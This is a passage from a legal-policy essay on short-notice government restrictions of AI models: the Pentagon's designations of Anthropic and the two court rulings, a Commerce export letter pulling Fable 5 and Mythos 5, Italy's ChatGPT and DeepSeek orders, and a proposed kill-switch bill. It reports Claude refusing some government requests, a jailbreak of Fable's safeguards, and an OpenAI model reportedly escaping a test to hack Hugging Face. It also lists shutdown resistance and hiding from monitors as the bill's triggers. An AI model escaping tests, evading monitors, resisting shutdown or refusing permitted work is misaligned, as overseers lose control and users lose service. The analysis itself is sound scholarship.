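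For AI systems, the strength of this argument depends on what the authority wants to do. Seizing a model's weights is much like seizing the yacht, because the provider can copy the files and send them abroad within hours. The authority could meet that risk with a short order, made without notice, to preserve the files and send no copies elsewhere, and then hear the provider before doing anything more. The argument is weakest for exclusion from government purchasing, because a provider warned of it can do little to obstruct it. When an authority wants to withdraw a model because of a security flaw, it can warn the provider in confidence, since the people who must not learn of the flaw are usually attackers. The provider may also be able to act faster than officials. Food law relies on this even when lives are at risk, by giving the company the first chance to stop selling.

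## Why did two US courts disagree about excluding Anthropic's models from defence work?

On March 3, 2026, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In August a federal trial judge in San Francisco struck one down, partly because the department had not heard the company first. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the other stand. It held by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a later hearing was enough. Differences between the statutes explain much of the disagreement. The judges also disagreed about whether the department had needed to hurry and whether an earlier answer from Anthropic could have changed anything.

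### From a contract dispute to two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose account of these events the parties largely accepted, the defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

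In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

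Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted his ban at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. A little over an hour after that post, Hegseth posted his own order, which ended with "This decision is final." Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, completed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth made both designations on March 3. Anthropic received letters about them on March 4. That morning Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract. The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

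Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction that suspended the two posts and one of the designations but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and a three-judge panel refused on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war. The panel did expedite the case.

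The injunction of March 26 therefore gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The company remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported at the time.

Anthropic had meanwhile contested the remaining designation within the department. The department reaffirmed it on June 3, two weeks after the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic challenged this decision too. The court joined the two cases. Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit gave its own on September 25.

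### The two statutes

Lin's case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted it after concluding in 2010 that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. An excluded company has no statutory right to notice or a hearing. The safeguards are all within the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which measures he considered and why he rejected them. The department's regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin presumed that Congress gave companies no role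 in the process because it was thinking of foreign adversaries, most of whom have no due process rights.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This statute gives the supplier a part in the procedure:

1. The head of the agency gives the supplier notice and an opportunity to respond.
2. The head of the agency then makes a written determination that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would reasonably do. The determination must also name the kinds of purchasing action the agency may take.
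3. The agency may take those actions. It can refuse to contract with the supplier, and it can stop its contractors from using the supplier in work for the agency.
4. The supplier has 60 days from notification to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the exclusion. No other court may do so.

The agency head may "temporarily" delay the notice after determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Once the agency has dealt with that interest, it must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. According to a National Law Review analysis of the ruling, Hegseth made such a determination on March 3. Unlike the Secretary in the *Hesai* case, he could therefore rely on a statute that expressly allows a later hearing in an emergency.

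| | Lin's case | D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last words of the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the company before exclusion | Statute does not require it | Statute requires it, except in an emergency |
| Acts under review | Both posts, the designation, and other agencies' orders to stop using Claude | The designation and its reaffirmation in June |
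| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

### Why Lin required a prior hearing

Lin applied the Mathews test. She found that Anthropic had a protected interest under the stigma-plus doctrine, but accepted that a genuine and urgent national security need could outweigh it. The result therefore depended on how likely the department was to make a mistake without hearing from Anthropic first, and on whether it could have waited.

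Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and she had unusually clear evidence that he was mistaken. In response to the warning, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work said in sworn statements that the company hands over a finished model and then has no access to it, even to see what the department types. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone can use it.

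The government did not dispute any of this. As late as March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. The department's lawyers later said that access to deployed models was not its true concern. The lawsuit in effect did what a prior hearing would have done, and the department gave up its main factual claim within three weeks of the designation.

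The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, so it had ample time to write to the company first. The government had also offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such tampering. It could not claim a need for secrecy either, because it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. She contrasted the case with freezing a terrorist group's bank account.

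The government's other conduct made its claim of urgency harder to believe. Michael was still trying to close a deal with Anthropic the day after the designation, and by April officials were discussing how the government might work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive areas. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

She also found that the department had skipped the safeguards in section 3252 itself. Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulations gave that task to the intelligence under secretary. He explained that a reorganisation had moved the responsibility to his office, but nobody had amended the regulations. He was also negotiating the contract, so he had a stake in making the company give way while he assessed how dangerous it was. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his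 six identical letters to Congress discussed any. Ordinary purchasing rules would have let the department stop using Claude, and they already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on free speech, finding that officials had punished it for criticising them in public. She rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Because the department had violated both the substance and the procedure of section 3252, she set the designation aside instead of leaving it in force for the department to repair, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai.

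### Why the D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, began with a different danger, that Claude might refuse government requests. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

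MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the central step of Katsas's argument, that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract limits by training them into Claude. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system relying on the model might fail to engage. For example, if an air-defence system relied on Claude and an incoming attack looked to the model like a case of autonomous killing, a model trained to avoid such killing might decline to act without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Anthropic's proof that it could not reach deployed models fully answered Michael's original fear, but it does not address the risk of a refusal that comes from training.

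Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department, while Judge Katsas wrote that it could enforce its restrictions through training. These descriptions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Anthropic can train its next model to refuse certain uses, even though it cannot enforce a contract through a model already in use.

The courts read the incidents behind the dispute differently. Lin saw no sign of malice in Claude's refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By her account, the overseas dispute rested on a report that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had assured the department before the designation that he had no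 objection. These incidents show very little if the issue is whether Anthropic is a saboteur. They are more relevant if the issue is whether Claude may refuse an order, although they are better evidence about the commercial product than about the version built for the military.

The wording of section 4713 allowed Katsas to treat refusals as the issue. According to the National Law Review, he held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" give the whole definition a hostile sense. He replied that the statute addresses what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises a similar argument from the think tank's brief supporting the government, that a supplier able to withhold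 or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

This reading covers many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, asks whether a cloud company becomes a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off customers who do not pay. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A defender of the ruling can reply that the statute still requires the Secretary to find exclusion necessary, and that Anthropic differed from its competitors by insisting on limits the department would not accept.

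Katsas also accepted that no less intrusive measure would be enough. In his view, the department could choose a "clean break" over a slow, expensive review of every system that used Claude. He doubted Anthropic's claim that being branded a threat had seriously harmed it, since its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. He also thought that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence of Anthropic's success because it came after her injunction.

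On due process, the D.C. Circuit held that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. The majority considered this sufficient because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Katsas pointed out that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic objected that the department had kept using Claude and working with the company, but Katsas regarded this work as limited. He also found that responding only after the exclusion had not disadvantaged Anthropic, because it did get to respond and the Secretary did not change his mind.

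How promptly Anthropic was notified depends on which document counts as notice. The letter reached Anthropic a day after the determination was made, but the determination itself did not arrive until March 19, as Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief. By then the company had already filed its challenge and asked for an emergency suspension. The government filed its reply to that request the same day the determination arrived.

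The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, and would have done so whatever the company said in public.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of section 4713. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific words before it. On that approach, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". If it covered any change to a product's behaviour, she argued, the words about hostile conduct would be redundant.

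Henderson's practical worry was that, when bargaining with the government, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from foreign saboteurs, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is a very different case. Katsas answered that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "an adversary". But that wording settles only whose conduct counts, and Henderson's point was about the kind of conduct.

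Her reading would also affect procedure. If the department had to show deception or subversion, Anthropic's intentions would be in dispute, and a company can usefully give evidence about its intentions before an official decides. Under the majority's reading, Anthropic had already admitted the main fact, that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

### Where the courts' views of procedure conflict

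Many of the two courts' conclusions are compatible. Only Lin reviewed the posts, which barred Anthropic from every federal agency and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors, and it had offered Anthropic no agency hearing about the posts, either before or after they were made. Katsas's reasoning about section 4713 does not make the posts lawful. He also accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, a finding that mattered under the statute she applied but not under section 4713.

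The courts disagreed about the two designations Hegseth made on March 3. Anthropic learned of both on March 4 and could ask the department to reconsider afterwards. Lin held that this sequence violated the Constitution, and Katsas held that it did not.

The two courts were partly judging different kinds of error. Section 3252 required the Secretary to assess whether an adversary might commit sabotage, and he could easily be wrong about Anthropic's abilities or intentions. Section 4713, as Katsas read it, required much less. On that reading, the parties disagreed mainly about whether a supplier should be able to set limits on military use, and a hearing was unlikely to settle a disagreement they had already spent months on. An earlier answer would therefore probably not have saved the contract on the majority's reading of the statute, and the department's refusal to change its position in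 June gives this some support.

The department's refusal in June to reverse the decision is weaker support than Katsas suggested. By then Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and the department was defending it in two courts. Officials in that position have strong reasons not to reverse themselves, so their refusal does not show how they would have responded in February. A prior hearing is supposed to reach officials before they have committed themselves. An earlier answer from Anthropic might also have changed the stated reasons or narrowed the exclusion, even if the department had still ended the contract.

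Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had declined to presume that an answer would have made no difference, and Lin quoted that passage against the government. The later panel had more evidence on this point, because the department had by then considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them. The panel could also have drawn support from the appeals court above Lin, which upheld the designation in *Al Haramain* because it was confident that a fair procedure would have produced the same result.

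On urgency, Katsas could cite a formal finding by the Secretary and the war with Iran. The statute in Lin's case requires no such finding, and she did not discuss the war in her order. Judges have good reason to hesitate before telling a defence department in wartime that it could have waited. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Wrongly ordering a delay might have harmed soldiers, while a wrongful exclusion would cost a very rich company money.

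The war explains why the department wanted reliable systems, but not why it could not send Anthropic its reasons first. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, announced it on February 27 and made it on March 3. He could have sent the grounds at any point in that week without delaying anything. Waiting ten more days for a reply would have added less than 6 per cent to the 180-day removal period. A warning would not have defeated the purpose of the exclusion, because Anthropic already knew it was coming and could do nothing to the copies the department held. If the department needed to stop putting Claude into new systems at once, a short freeze would have achieved that while the two sides exchanged letters.

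On the evidence described in the two rulings, Lin's view of the timing is more convincing, but Katsas's view of the likely outcome is stronger, provided that his reading of the statute is right.

### Appeals and requests for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or through the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition accuses the majority of turning a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor, excusing as harmless the Secretary's bypassing of the statute's notice and response provisions, ruling in conflict with the court's own due process precedents, and ignoring direct evidence of retaliation. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly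 significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The government appealed against Lin's first injunction on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After Lin's final ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. That appeal would go to the court that decided *Al Haramain*. In the meantime, Anthropic remains excluded from defence work despite Lin's order, because the section 4713 designation is enough to exclude it.

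## What happened when governments stopped access to a model at short notice?

Anthropic lost one group of customers because of the Department of War's designation in March 2026. In June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter, and within hours no customer anywhere could use its two newest models.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a limited group could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that pass questions about hacking or biology to another model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

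The government had no licensing system for AI models. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give officials up to 30 days to examine a new model before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

### The letter of June 12

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

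Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed led to the order. The jailbreak in that report amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

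The government's account is much more alarming. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Both accounts could be partly true, because a technique that finds minor flaws in one test may find serious ones in another. An engineer from each side could have run the technique on Fable and on GPT-5.5 and compared the results, perhaps in a day.

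Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had any warning. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, wrote that there was no warning or transition period. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios much the same.

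If Sacks is right, Anthropic knew what the government wanted and had a chance to object, much as John Barchi, the suspended horse trainer, did in his informal exchange with New York's racing officials. That still falls short of the notice the D.C. Circuit required for Hesai, because there is no sign that anyone told Anthropic which legal power the government meant to use, or gave it the evidence in a form it could test. A proper warning would at least have made it clear that a ban on foreign users would cut off Americans too. Officials may have known that already, since by Sacks's account they had wanted the model pulled.

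### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

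Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis odd. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the ban covered every foreign national, and Commerce did not specify in the letter what military-intelligence use the ban was meant to prevent. Commerce also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

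Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

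Commerce's best reply is that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In "distillation", a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review found the reply unconvincing because a skilled programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

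Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. This theory would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the ban, the department would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

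### What export law leaves for a court to decide

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread the law would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. For export controls, Congress has closed most of that route. Section 4821 of Title 50, reproduced in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, exempts export-control decisions from nearly all of the act. The missing protections are:

- public notice and comment before a new rule (section 553 of Title 5);
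- a formal hearing and a decision based on its record, where another statute calls for one (sections 554, 556 and 557);
- the right to appear with a lawyer, and a brief statement of the grounds when an agency refuses a request (section 555);
- in most cases, written notice and a chance to comply before an agency withdraws a licence (section 558);
- the right to sue under the act, to ask a court to postpone the decision, and to have it struck down as arbitrary or capricious (sections 701 to 706).

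Governments sometimes have a good reason to give little notice. If the US Commerce Department announced a month ahead that a certain chip would need a licence, foreign buyers would spend the month stocking up. This reason is weaker for a model on the provider's own servers. An attacker could use the model heavily during the warning period but could not keep a copy, and the provider could cut off access as soon as the period ended.

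The section has two exceptions, both for penalties. The department must give notice and hold a hearing on the record before it can fine a company for breaking export rules or the related rules on foreign boycotts. Anthropic would therefore have had a hearing before any fine for disobeying the letter, but it had none before the letter took effect.

Despite the exemption, a company can still sue on two grounds: that the department violated the Constitution, or that it acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it. The second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the department's export blacklist, and the D.C. Circuit said that a company making this argument must show an extreme and obvious error. Doubts about the June letter would probably not meet that standard, so a judge could share them and still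 leave the letter in force. Rozenshtein thought the letter's legal framework plausible on its face, and Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain".

A due process claim would have been stronger. Under *Hesai*, Anthropic could have argued that it was owed a prior hearing. The government would have pointed to the danger of cyberattacks and to its earlier requests. It might also have argued that Anthropic had no constitutionally protected interest, because the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That argument fits poorly with a ban that also covered foreigners living in the United States.

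Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. On June 23 another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in Washington over the order, arguing among other things that using a model in the cloud does not release its technology. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later.

### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. An annex to his letter listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so the company's foreign engineers could work on the model again after two weeks.

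Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after the order had been in force for 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, according to his letter, Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

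Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the President had disclaimed any power to require such approval in an order four weeks earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic had worked with officials on undisclosed risks of Mythos. Without knowing what Anthropic changed, an outsider cannot tell whether the export control removed a real danger or lasted until officials realised they had overestimated one.

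In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, assesses models. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

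A licence application for one shipment may therefore get more scrutiny inside the government than an order that withdraws a model worldwide. A review by other departments would have put the evidence before officials who had not already decided, though it would not have given Anthropic a chance to speak.

The main advantage of such a letter is speed, but critics thought the government had given up too much for it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser (2026) objected in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard way to evaluate such a risk and no proportionate remedy when it found one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters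 to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If that is right, either those models were safer than Anthropic claimed or Commerce was treating similar cases differently, and nobody can tell which without a published assessment.

The letter also affected companies that did not receive one. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary scheme now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that complies with such a request has no order to challenge, so it cannot get even the narrow review that export law allows.

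### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT by ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, with no prior hearing, though the law allows such orders to be challenged in court. The Garante's president signed it alone, under an emergency rule that requires the full board to ratify such decisions afterwards.

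The Garante published the order the next day. It set out four objections:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing prevented children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it would do, and could challenge the order in an ordinary court. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy on March 31. The two sides met by video on April 5, and on April 11 the Garante issued a list of conditions. By the end of the month OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age. It had until September to introduce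 a proper system for checking ages, and could operate in the meantime. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

The Garante's case for urgency was weak in places. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and OpenAI had collected much of the training data before that, so giving two weeks' notice would have changed little. The leak of users' chat titles and payment details on March 20 and the risk to children were better reasons to act quickly. But after imposing the ban, the Garante told OpenAI what was wrong and, within two weeks, what would end the ban. Other AI companies could read those conditions and check their own products against them, which nobody could do with the terms on which Fable returned.

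The order was also easier to limit to the users it covered, because OpenAI could block Italian users roughly by their location, whereas Anthropic could not block users by nationality. An authority that asks a provider beforehand how it would comply can find out whether the order would affect users it wasn't meant to cover.

The Garante gave the Chinese company DeepSeek slightly more warning. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two firms behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, from what sources and for what purposes, and whether they stored the data in China. They had 20 days to reply, which gave them a real chance to answer, but they responded almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the Garante called this answer wholly inadequate, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.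 It announced no list of conditions like the one it had given OpenAI, and a remedy would have been hard to negotiate with companies that said the law did not apply to them.

In January 2024, after ChatGPT had returned, the Garante sent OpenAI written charges and gave it 30 days to answer. In November it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and make it fund a six-month public information campaign, and it announced both on December 20. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. It appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

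So OpenAI had months of procedure before it faced a fine, which is the easiest measure to reverse. It had none before the ban, when it lost four weeks of Italian business that no court could restore. American export law similarly provides for a hearing before a penalty but not before a ban. OpenAI also couldn't count on a quick review after the ban. The Rome court annulled the fine about 15 months after its announcement. At that speed, it would have decided a challenge to the ChatGPT ban more than a year after the ban had ended, although it might have suspended the ban sooner, as it did the fine.

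### A bill to give Homeland Security a shutdown power

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a power designed for AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says they did so because an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos.

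The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest providers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
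2. The Secretary orders action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which may be anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The provider carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating data, and tells users how the order affects them as far as it can.
4. It has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile.
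5. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not respond in that time, the request fails.
6. The provider can go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

A covered incident must happen outside structured testing. Covered incidents include cases where a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

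This definition may not cover either of the events that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The Fable jailbreak seems to fall outside the definition too. Both sides described a person persuading the model to do something its safeguards should have prevented, and neither reported that it had killed anyone or done damage on that scale. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a single model, then Fable 5 would have been exempt until at least 2027, because it was released in June 2026. The bill would let the Secretary change the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the definition of an incident.

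A narrow trigger protects providers, because it is harder for a government to use against a company it merely dislikes. Once an incident has happened, though, the bill offers few safeguards. The Secretary need not warn the provider, show it any evidence or give it reasons. A report to Congress must describe the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. A provider might have to write its request for reconsideration within 48 hours without knowing what it is supposed to have done. The official who issued the order also decides the request, whereas a pilot who loses her licence in an emergency can go to a separate board within the same period.

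The bill improves on export law in two ways. It provides for preserving the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown is reversible, at least technically. It also contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the D.C. Circuit could ask whether the order was arbitrary, instead of looking only for an extreme and obvious error. Fines follow the familiar pattern of requiring notice and an opportunity for a hearing first. After that, a provider that defies an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

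The five-day limit would protect a provider better if the order lapsed when the Secretary missed the deadline. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a different bill on November 10 with a similar rule. It would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and a developer could release the model if the agency did not finish in time. Such a rule gives officials a reason to hurry. But after a real incident, it would be dangerous for a shutdown order to lapse only because the agency was short of staff, so a shutdown law might let the Secretary renew the order for a few days with written reasons.

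On November 26 the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also backed a compulsory kill switch. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills die when a Congress ends, but Lieu could reintroduce this one in a friendlier House.

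| Safeguard | US order on Fable and Mythos (2026) | Italian order on ChatGPT (2023) | Italian order on DeepSeek (2025) | Italian fine on OpenAI (2024) | US shutdown bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Informal request, by the government's account | None | Questions two days earlier | Written charges nine months earlier | None required |
| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | Published the next day | Announced the same day | Published | Report to Congress, with no deadline |
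| Chance to answer | Talks after the order | Within 20 days after the order | Reply to the questions, before the order | In writing, before the decision | Request within 48 hours after the order |
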